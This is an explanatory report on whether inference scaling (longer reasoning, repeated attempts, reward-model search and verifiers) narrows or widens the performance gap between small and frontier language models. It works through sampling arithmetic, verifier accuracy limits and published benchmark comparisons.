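# Whether inference scaling narrows or widens the gap between small and frontier AI models

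## What it means for the gap to narrow or widen

For years, developers improved large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, mainly by training larger models on more data. After OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it also became common to have a trained model do more computation on each question before answering. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) calls the first method training scaling and the second inference scaling, which is also known as test-time compute.

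A developer pays for training once, before release, while whoever runs the model pays for inference on each question and can choose to spend ten or a thousand times the usual amount. Someone with a weak model can therefore get better results without training anything, but so can the owner of a frontier model, one of the most capable available at a given date. Whether the weak model catches up or falls further behind depends on how much each model gains from the extra spending and on what one holds equal when comparing them.

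### Tokens, parameters and the price of a token

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary, picks a likely one, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text. A 200-token answer takes 200 passes through the model, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains.

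Each pass uses the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Inference means using the model after training, normally without changing those numbers. A user can influence the answer by putting a manual or a code file into the prompt, but this doesn't change the parameters.

The number of parameters in a model largely determines how much computation it needs to produce a token. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) approximates this as two operations per parameter, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. By that rule, a model with 8 billion parameters can produce nearly nine tokens with the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one. The rule is crude because it leaves out the work of moving data through memory. It also needs adjusting for models that send each token through only part of the network.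 Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them, called active parameters, for each token. It therefore does only as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model, although the hardware still has to hold all 35 billion.

### Three ways to spend more

The most familiar way to use more compute at inference is longer reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, which lets it try an approach, notice an error and start again. Agents, which are models that use tools, extend this over many actions, such as running code, reading the error message, editing the code and running it again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this serial spending. Its *More compute, more capability* describes one long trajectory, with room to explore and fix mistakes.

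Repeated attempts use the computation in parallel instead. The model starts afresh many times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the answers differ. Researchers then measure coverage, also written pass@k, which is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. To benefit from coverage, a user needs a way to identify a correct attempt. This requires a verifier, which is anything that judges whether a candidate answer is right. Test suites serve as verifiers for much of programming, and proof checkers do so for formal mathematics. Elsewhere, verifiers make mistakes, and much of the gain can disappear. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) treats this selection problem as one of two bottlenecks, along with the delay from generating many complete solutions. The simplest selection rule, best-of-N, keeps whichever of N candidates the verifier rates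 highest.

Search uses the verifier earlier, to score partial solutions, and the system continues the promising ones and drops the rest. Beam search, for instance, keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at every step. According to *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), such methods typically rely on verifiers or on process reward models, which are verifiers trained to score each step of a solution rather than only its final answer. Many systems combine all of these approaches, and *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) classifies the combinations as hybrid scaling. Researchers still disagree about whether the same amount of computation is better used serially or in parallel.

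### What an effort setting does

Most users encounter inference scaling as a setting for reasoning effort. OpenAI's developer documentation lists the values none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though a given model may not support all of them. Higher effort makes the model reason at greater length. Users do not see the reasoning tokens but pay for them at the same rate as ordinary output. A separate "pro" mode makes the model do even more work and can be combined with any effort level the model supports.

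According to Anthropic, the model receives the chosen effort level along with the prompt and has learned in training how to behave at each level. At high effort it reads more files, runs more tests and double-checks more before stopping. In Inkling, a model documented in Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, the user picks a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the software writes it into a message at the start of the conversation. *E1*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposes a reinforcement-learning method for teaching a model to follow such a relative setting, so that the user doesn't have to guess in advance how many tokens a problem will take.

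Effort therefore influences how many tokens a model uses but doesn't cap them. A separate parameter sets a hard limit and cuts the response off when it reaches that number of tokens, even in mid-sentence. If the limit is low and effort is high, the model can reach the limit while still reasoning, and the user pays for those tokens without getting an answer.

A "high" effort setting can mean quite different numbers of tokens on different models. Defaults also differ, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set to medium and Inkling to high. Raschka counts three sizes of GPT-5.6 with five or six effort settings each, so that one name covers at least fifteen combinations of price and performance. A claim that some small model "beats GPT-5.6" is close to meaningless unless the writer specifies the size and effort setting.

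### Small, cheap, open-weight and older

A "weaker" model may be small, cheap to run, open-weight or older. People who ask whether weaker models are catching up often conflate these properties, though a model can have one without the others. A small model has few parameters relative to the frontier models of its time. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

Open-weight models can be enormous. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for any home computer to run. The analyst scaling01 (2026) calls it by far the largest open-weight model in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* There are also cheap models with closed weights, such as GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends to customers who want the lowest cost. OpenAI sells access to it without releasing the weights.

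The gap between a small and a large model also depends on when each was released. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 144.9 on a capability index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released five months earlier, has the same score, although it has about a trillion parameters and Qwen 3.5 Flash has a small fraction of that number. The uncertainty around both scores is wide, but the smaller model probably reached about the same level because of better training. If an experiment compares a recent small model using inference scaling with an old large one, some of the benefit of better training will be attributed to inference scaling, unless the experiment also shows how the small model performs without the extra computation.

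A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per finished task. Anthropic tells its customers that a frontier model often solves a hard problem for less than a smaller model would, and that a frontier model at low or medium effort often outperforms an older one at maximum effort, though Anthropic has an interest in saying so because it sells frontier models. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents lay out analog circuits, provides independent evidence of how much token use can differ. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged a score of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million. GLM-5.3 would cost less per task only if its tokens sold for less than a third of the price of Astra's, and its layouts would still score lower on average. For tasks that either pass or fail, the fairest measure is cost per success, which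 is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

### One pair of models, several gaps

"Capability curve" is AISI's term for a plot of a model's score against the amount of computation it is allowed to use. A conventional benchmark result is one point on this curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

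In a hypothetical example, a small model scores 20% and a large one 40% when each can read and write at most 1 million tokens per task. Each tenfold increase in this token budget adds 10 points to the small model's score and 15 to the large one's, so at 100 million tokens they score 40% and 70%.

When both models use the same number of tokens, the gap has widened from 20 points to 30. But on the same curves, the small model now scores 40%, which is what the large model scored at the start. If the large model's default is 1 million tokens and most of its users never change it, someone willing to wait while the small model uses more tokens can match the score those users get.

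The gap can also be measured at equal cost. If the small model's tokens cost a fiftieth as much as the large model's, a run of 100 million of them costs as much as 2 million of the large model's, or twice the large model's original run. For the price of that original run, the small model gets 50 million tokens and scores about 37%, which is 3 points behind the large model. With a hundred times that budget, the large model scores 70% and the small model about 57%, a gap of 13 points. With a quarter of the original budget, the two tie at about 31%, provided the trends also hold at smaller budgets. Below that, the small model would score higher for the same money.

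Brown and colleagues made comparisons of this sort in 2024, using models that are now well behind the frontier. They gave Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters the same total computation. The smaller model had higher coverage on two sets of mathematics word problems and on formal proofs, but the larger one was almost always the better use of computation on competitive programming. They also compared the cost of solving a set of real software bugs. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of them for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. DeepSeek's model was cheap and open-weight, but it was not small, with 236 billion parameters. The result shows that a weaker model with five attempts can outperform stronger models at the ordinary setting of one attempt,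 but it doesn't show how Claude would have done with five.

Comparing models at equal token budgets can also mislead because a limit on the length of each answer hurts the wordier model more. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version of itself that had received further reinforcement learning, using the same 1,000 problems. With answers capped at 8,000 tokens, the original hit the cap 30.6% of the time and the retrained version 12.2%. At 32,000 tokens, those figures fell to 5.6% and 0.4%. The data supported the conclusion that the original overtakes the retrained version when both get many attempts at the higher cap, but there was no crossover at 8,000 tokens.

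Release lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months and the average difference on its index at 8 points. There is no simple conversion between the two figures. OpenAI's progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was also about 8 points, but it took more than eight months. This is partly because Epoch counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one once the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag becomes six months. The lag can also stay constant while the difference in points grows, if frontier progress speeds up. Lag also depends on the token budget. AISI measured it on cybersecurity tasks with five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. With a larger budget, models whose scores rise faster with more tokens would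 have pulled ahead, and the same release dates could have given a longer lag.

### Many attempts at one task

For repeated attempts the arithmetic is exact. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Let p be 1% for a small model and 10% for a large one on some task.

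| Attempts by each model | Small model | Large model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% | about 56 |
| 25 | 22.2% | 92.8% | about 71 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.997% | about 37 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100% | under 1 |

The gap grows nearly eightfold, peaks near 25 attempts, and then almost disappears, though neither model has changed. At first each extra attempt adds roughly p to the chance of success, so the large model gains ten times as fast. Later the large model has almost nothing left to gain, and the small model catches up. An experimenter who stopped at 10 attempts would report that inference scaling widens the gap, and one who compared 25 attempts with 500 would report that it narrows the gap.

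The exchange rate, however, stays constant. The small model needs about 10.5 attempts to match each attempt by the large one, at every level of success. If its attempts cost a fiftieth as much, it can make 50 for the price of one by the large model, which gives it a 39.5% chance of success against the large model's 10%. The earlier example had the same price ratio, but there the small model was behind at equal cost on all but the smallest budgets. Brown and colleagues found something like a constant exchange rate in real data. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the curves for models from the same family were S-shaped with similar slopes, but shifted sideways from each other.

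A benchmark contains many tasks, each with its own p, and the single-attempt score doesn't show how p varies across them. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) illustrates this with two imaginary models that both score 50% on one try. Model A has an even chance of solving each task, while Model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. With more attempts, A approaches 100% and B stays at 50%. In general, coverage climbs towards the share of tasks on which p is above zero. Where p is zero, (1 − p)^n equals 1 for every n, so no number of attempts closes the gap.

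In practice, a tiny p is as bad as zero. Yang calculates that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes 92% over 256 attempts, but a 0.01% chance becomes only 2.5%. Brown and colleagues found both large gains and none in Pythia, a family of small open-weight models. The version with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On competitive programming, none of the Pythia models they tested, which had up to 12 billion parameters, solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. That many failures on a task can't prove that p is zero, only that it is very probably below about 0.03%.

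p also depends on more than a model's size. Yang describes two competition problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After further reinforcement learning, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. On problems like the second, more attempts by the retrained models mostly repeated the same wrong answer.

High coverage can also come from luck. Dragoi and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on probability problems whose test set had only 30 distinct answers, and it reached 100% with 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among those 30 answers would find the right one within 100 tries 97% of the time. The researchers suggest counting only the tasks that a model solves in at least a stated proportion of its attempts. The right standard depends on the use. A student who cannot check the answers gains nothing from one lucky hit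 among many attempts, but a programmer with a reliable test suite needs only one program that works.

### Ceilings

In the table above, the large model's score stops moving after 100 attempts because it has no room left to rise. Strong models often score near the maximum on real benchmarks too. Suppose extra reasoning halves the failures of two models, taking one from 60% to 80% and the other from 94% to 97%. The gap between them shrinks from 34 points to 17, although both eliminated the same fraction of their errors. In the straight-line example, the large model also reaches the limit, scoring 100% at 10 billion tokens when the small one is at 60%, so the gap can only shrink from then on.

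In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the highest result so far and the differences between them fall within statistical noise. They found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, more often in older ones. The highest attainable score can also be below 100%. Brown and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B could not get every problem in a grade-school set marked correct because one of the official answers was wrong.

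*SimGuide* (2026) gives a small example of how a benchmark's maximum score can hide an effect. It compares ways of giving a planning agent information about its user's preferences. The benchmark detected all five differences under study with Llama 3.3 70B and three with GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it detected only two, because so many of Claude's plans already had perfect scores. If the study had tested more computation instead of better information about the user, the same benchmark would suggest that weaker models benefit more.

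Very hard benchmarks tend to have the opposite effect. If the weak model's per-attempt success rate, p, is near zero on almost every task, extra attempts raise only the strong model's score, and the gap appears to widen until someone tests with a far larger budget or an easier benchmark.

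## A 1-billion-parameter model against a 405-billion one, and the limit set by the verifier

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, February 2025) reported that a model with 1 billion parameters had outscored one with 405 billion on competition mathematics. Both were versions of Meta's Llama 3. The small model made hundreds of attempts at each problem, while the large one answered once. A third model scored the small model's attempts, and those scores decided which answer counted. The researchers tried seven scoring models, all larger than the small model, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters.

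The experiments covered Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions, and AIME24, the much harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. AIME24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### How a reward model guides the search

The scoring models were process reward models, which Liu and colleagues used in three ways. Most experiments had budgets of N = 4, 16, 64 or 256.

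In best-of-N, the reward model scores every step of each finished solution, and the solution's overall score is its lowest, last or average step score. The system then picks either the solution with the highest score or the final answer whose solutions have the highest combined score.

In beam search with N = 16, the generating model writes 16 possible first steps, and the system keeps the four with the highest scores. The model then writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

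Diverse verifier tree search splits the same budget into four separate trees and keeps the best candidate in each, which preserves four different beginnings. In ordinary beam search, the four candidates it keeps can all share one mistaken idea that happened to get a high score.

The best method depends on the model and the problem. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search worked better on harder ones. For the 72-billion-parameter model, best-of-N worked better at every difficulty. Liu and colleagues suggest that small models, unlike large ones, need a verifier to guide each intermediate step.

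The idea of matching the method to the problem came from *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), which compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger. Liu and colleagues added that the choice should also depend on the reward model. They define the optimal settings as those most likely to produce the correct answer to a given problem. A user with a new problem doesn't know that answer and has to guess the best settings from similar problems, so they may get somewhat lower scores than those below.

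### What the small models scored

| Model | Extra computation | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | None | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Search | 66.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Search, N = 512 | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Search | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | None beyond its own reasoning | 94.8 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | None beyond its own reasoning | 92.4 | 63.3 |
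| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | Search | 95.2 | 83.3 |

The result in the title depends on a difference of 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, when the sampling error on each score is about two points. On AIME24, the 1-billion-parameter model solved three problems and the 405-billion one solved seven. The small model's AIME24 score also fell when the budget doubled from 256 to 512, though only by two problems. The small model often failed to mark its final answer in the required format, so the researchers used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to extract its answers.

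The 3-billion-parameter model is the better evidence. It beat the 405-billion one on both tests, by 21 problems on MATH-500 and two on AIME24.

In both comparisons, the large model wrote one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable next token, without voting or a reward model. Its prompt asked for a concise solution to simple problems and numbered steps for longer ones, with the answer in a box at the end. Like Brown and colleagues' comparison on software bugs, the experiment can't show how the stronger model would have scored with the same help.

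The Qwen2.5 results allow a fairer comparison, because they cover every model size both with and without search. With a single answer, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.6 on MATH-500 and the 72-billion one scored 83.8. With search they scored 76.4 and 91.8, so the gap fell from 52 points to 15. Part of that drop is a ceiling effect, since the four models from 7 billion parameters upwards all scored between 90.6 and 91.8 with search. But search also eliminated a larger share of the smallest model's errors than of the largest model's, about 65% against 49%, so extra computation guided by a good reward model did narrow the gap on these problems.

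Better training still mattered more than search on the harder test, AIME24. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with search and the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 36.7. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen is the same size but was trained on 800,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, and it scored 63.3 with a single answer. With search added, it scored higher than o1 on both tests, so a small model did catch up through inference scaling, but only after training on a much larger model's solutions.

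### The size and training of the reward model

The small models' scores depended partly on the reward model used to judge their output. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 88.0 on MATH-500 with a reward model of its own size and 91.0 with the 72-billion-parameter one. The summary of results by model size uses the higher score.

A large reward model also adds computation. Liu and colleagues estimate that the 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 28% less computation at inference than the 405-billion-parameter one, but their comparison lists only the generating models, not the reward model. A model needs about as many operations to read a token as to write one, so a 72-billion-parameter reward model that reads everything a 3-billion-parameter model writes adds roughly 24 times the computation used for the writing. If the estimate leaves this out, the whole system used about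 18 times as much computation as the 405-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, it would have used about 2.4 times as much.

The small models also needed a reward model suited to scoring their solutions. A reward model is most accurate when trained on the generator's own solutions, but training one for every generator is expensive, so the researchers used reward models trained on other models' solutions. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, search guided by four of the reward models improved a lot as the budget grew. Search guided by the other three, which were trained on solutions from older models, did worse than a majority vote that ignored the scores. On AIME24, both generators tested in detail produced a correct answer far more often as the number of attempts increased, but the reward models often failed to select it.

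The paper shows how this happens with a problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong answer, 660, when guided by one reward model and the correct answer, 2220, when guided by another. Both final answers scored 0.81. The first reward model was trained on shorter solutions and tended to reward short ones. In a geometry example, a solution that confused two sides of a triangle scored 0.99 for its wrong final answer.

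### A cap that more attempts don't raise

A simple calculation shows why the verifier's quality matters so much. Suppose a model is right with probability p on each attempt, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts wrong answers at rate f. The system draws answers until one passes, then returns it.

On any single draw, the chance of a correct answer that passes is p, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is (1 − p)f. A rejected answer changes nothing, because the next draw has the same odds. The answer that finally passes is therefore correct with probability

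p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression. With more attempts, some answer is more likely to pass the verifier, but a passing answer is no more likely to be correct.

| Wrong answers that pass (f) | Model right 5% of the time | Model right 50% of the time | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no verifier) | 5% | 50% | 45 |
| 25% | 17% | 80% | 63 |
| 5% | 51% | 95% | 44 |
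| 1% | 84% | 99% | 15 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A verifier that accepts a quarter of wrong answers (f = 25%) helps both models but widens the gap between them. When f is 5%, the gap is about its original size. Only a very accurate verifier brings the weak model close to the strong one when both use it. The weak model can more easily match a single unchecked answer from the strong one, but that still requires f below about 5.3%. The weak model also reaches its limit quickly, because the system stops at the first answer that passes, which takes about ten attempts on average when f is 5%.

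Verifiers also reject some correct answers. If f is zero, the model only needs more attempts. If f is above zero, these rejections lower the cap, because wrong answers then make up a larger share of what passes. Rejecting half of the correct answers has the same effect on the cap as doubling f.

One way around the cap is to collect many answers that pass and take a vote, instead of returning the first. In the 5% row, about half of the weak model's accepted answers are correct. If the wrong ones are scattered over many values, the correct answer will be the most common and will win. Voting works for numbers, which are easy to compare, but much less well for programs or essays. It also fails when a model keeps making the same mistake, as Yang's retrained 1.5-billion-parameter model did on one competition problem.

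### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) describe this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks for which other researchers had since written much more thorough tests. They counted a program as accepted if it passed the original tests and as correct if it also passed the more thorough ones.

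One task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. More attempts would not have exposed the error, because that required a test with a decimal number.

Across many model families, programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For some models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. No amount of resampling against those tests would let such a model match GPT-4o.

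For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured an f of 25%. They classed 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy for the model, with an 87% success rate per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% success rate. With these figures, the formula caps accuracy at about 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy would rise from about 56% with one attempt to about 72% with unlimited attempts, but nearly two thirds of the accepted programs for hard tasks would contain errors.

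The harm from a wrong program can also outweigh the benefit of a correct one. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best policy for all four Llama models in this test was to stop after five attempts or fewer, even if computation was free. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, and on the hard ones that remain, a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best policy was to make no attempts.

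These experiments used old models and simple tasks. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, which makes the result less discouraging for small models than it first appears. If the extended tests had been the verifier, the faulty programs would have failed and the limit would have been higher. The limit depends on both the model and the tests, so a programmer can raise it by writing better tests. However, the researchers used tests written by people, and they expect that tests written by models could make the problem worse.

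Later work varies the strength of the verifier itself. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) tests programs on the LiveCodeBench benchmark with verifiers of increasing strength. The weakest accepts every program, three artificial ones reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the strongest uses the full set of public and private tests. By the formula above, even the verifier that rejects 75% of wrong programs would raise a model's accuracy from 5% to only 17%.

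### What remains with a perfect verifier

If f were zero, the cap would disappear and only the model's ability to produce a correct answer would matter. Researchers can simulate this by checking every attempt against an answer key. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, did so with nine models and eight kinds of task. It compared conventional models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with reasoning models, not small models with large ones.

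Their main measure was the gap between the best reasoning model's average score and the lowest score any model reached with five attempts and a perfect verifier. The gap was only 3.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 5.5 on SpatialMap, which asks about the relative positions of objects. It remained large on two sets of mathematics problems and on two classic computer science problems: 3SAT, which asks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points.

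The two tasks on which the gap nearly closed are weak evidence of catching up because both are multiple-choice. GPQA offers four options per question, so with a perfect verifier to reject wrong answers, five random guesses will find the right option 76% of the time. Lucky guesses are rarer in the four tasks where the gap stayed large, because the model had to produce a number, a route or a set of values.

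The researchers also gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts at the travelling salesman problem. On an easy set, its score rose from 42% to 95%, close to that of o1. On a hard set with more points to visit, its score hardly improved, which suggests that p was close to zero on most of those problems. The perfect verifier also helped o1, so even on tasks where GPT-4o matched o1's ordinary score, o1 could regain the lead by using more compute.

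*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with a perfect verifier, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 can match the 70-billion version and GPT-4o on MATH-500 and on MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs. Only the MiniF2F result transfers directly to practice, because anyone can use a proof checker, but a user with an unsolved mathematics problem has no answer key.

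Weaver tries to approach a perfect verifier by combining imperfect ones. It uses many reward models and judges, each with 72 billion parameters or fewer, to assess whether an answer is correct. It then estimates which are reliable from how they agree and disagree, using correct labels for about 1% of the data. With Llama 3.3 70B generating the answers, Weaver averaged 87.7% on a set of reasoning and mathematics tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 86.7%, and GPT-4o scored 69.0%.

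Weaver raised accuracy over a single attempt by 17.9 points for 8-billion-parameter models and 14.5 points for 70-billion ones, which narrows the gap only slightly. Running dozens of verifiers also takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter verifier to reproduce Weaver's scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy while using up to 99.97% less computation for verification. A verifier can therefore be very small if it is trained on larger models' scores for the same kind of task.

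### Small models judging their own answers

Having a small model check its own work, without a larger model, would take the least compute. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. They measured how much more often answers accepted by the verifier were correct than unchecked answers. This difference is the most that repeated sampling with that verifier can improve accuracy.

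Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a verifier in the same family, and most from one in a different family. A model tends to accept solutions that resemble its own reasoning, even when they contain mistakes. Larger models were more accurate verifiers overall, but more capable models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Someone limited to small open-weight models would therefore do better to have a model from another developer check the first model's answers.

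Reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, perhaps because their solutions already included one. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Training can improve self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. Combining those judgments with a majority vote consistently beat the vote alone. Models trained only to verify also solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and their solutions became shorter.

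Inference scaling can also improve the judge. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B found errors in solutions to very hard mathematics problems, using a score that takes both correct and faulty steps into account. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised the smaller model's score from 59.7 to 70.9 and the larger model's from 61.5 to 74.6, so the larger model's lead grew from about 2 points to 4. Letting the judge reason for longer worked better than collecting several quick judgments.

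### Whose mistakes are easier to catch

The table of caps uses the same f for weak and strong models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that f is higher for strong models when the verifier is a language model. They had 15 models, most of them with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, judge one another's answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3 32B, so f was 32% for the weaker model and 83% for the stronger one. Weak models contradict themselves and make other obvious errors. When strong models are wrong, they tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which makes the solution convincing.

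This difference favours the weaker model. Suppose one model is right 20% of the time and another 50%, and their wrong answers pass at the two rates above. If correct answers always pass, checking raises the first model's accuracy to 44% and the second's to 55%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 11. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the verifier, the gap between Google's Gemma 2 models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters fell from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across whole problem sets, verification usually closed 30–50% of the gap between weaker and stronger models.

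This result and the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues counted the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which depends on p as well as f. A weak model gets so few answers right that errors can make up a larger share of what passes, even if the verifier catches more of them. The verifiers also differ, since a coherent argument can mislead a language model but not a test suite, which only runs the program.

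The verifier in the Gemma experiment was a much stronger model, and replacing it with a small one would make verification less accurate on some problems. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B as verifiers. Qwen did about as well on very easy problems, very hard problems and answers from strong models, but neither verifier helped much in those cases. On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them. Language models often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results, so they reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. A small model is therefore usually a poor judge of answers to problems it can't solve, unless some other check is available.

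### Tasks with cheap exact checks

Small models have the best chance of catching up on problems where checking an answer is exact, takes little compute and is much easier than finding one. Multiplying two numbers shows whether they are the factors of a third. A completed Sudoku or a proposed solution to a 3SAT problem is quick to check against the rules. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, though, and not every proof is available in a form that Lean can process.

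Some tasks look similar but lack such a check. Measuring the length of a proposed route is easy, but showing that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the best one. Balachandran and colleagues could mark the travelling salesman answers only because they had computed exact solutions beforehand. When a mathematics problem is written in ordinary language, a reader can check the reasoning, but no simple program can confirm it without the answer. Software tests take little compute, but they can miss errors in cases they don't cover. Reward models and language-model judges apply to almost anything, but *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) reports that some judges reward particular trigger words regardless of the answer. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, the benchmarks for developing verifiers mostly cover code and mathematics,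 so researchers have less to build on in other fields.

In security work, checking a result can take an attacker almost no effort, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has succeeded. Someone looking for flaws in software, however, has to sort real ones from false alarms.

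## Longer reasoning in small and large models of the same family

Liu and colleagues' small models relied on a separate reward model, often a much larger one. A model can also use more computation on its own by writing out more reasoning before it answers. Comparing models of different sizes from one developer is the best way to see whether small or large models gain more from this, because their training differs least. Their training can still differ a lot, as it does between the two Inkling models.

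### Inkling-Small and Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026 and Inkling-Small two weeks later, both with open weights. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token, while Inkling-Small has 276 billion and uses 12 billion. Inkling-Small is small only compared with Inkling, since even a compressed copy needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory.

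Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) compares Inkling-Small with the larger Inkling at effort settings from minimal (0.01) to xhigh (0.99). It uses three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents work at a command line; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions; and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Inkling-Small scores higher than Inkling at every budget, and the curves end at 31.6% for Inkling-Small and 29.7% for Inkling.

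The horizontal axis of these curves is computation, estimated from active parameters and tokens written. For the same computation, Inkling-Small writes about 3.4 times as many tokens as Inkling, so it could score higher on these curves even if it were no better with the same number of tokens. But the extra tokens can't fully explain its performance. *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports independent tests in which the two models wrote almost the same amount, about 24,000 and 25,000 tokens per task, and scored 40 and 41 on the firm's index of nine evaluations.

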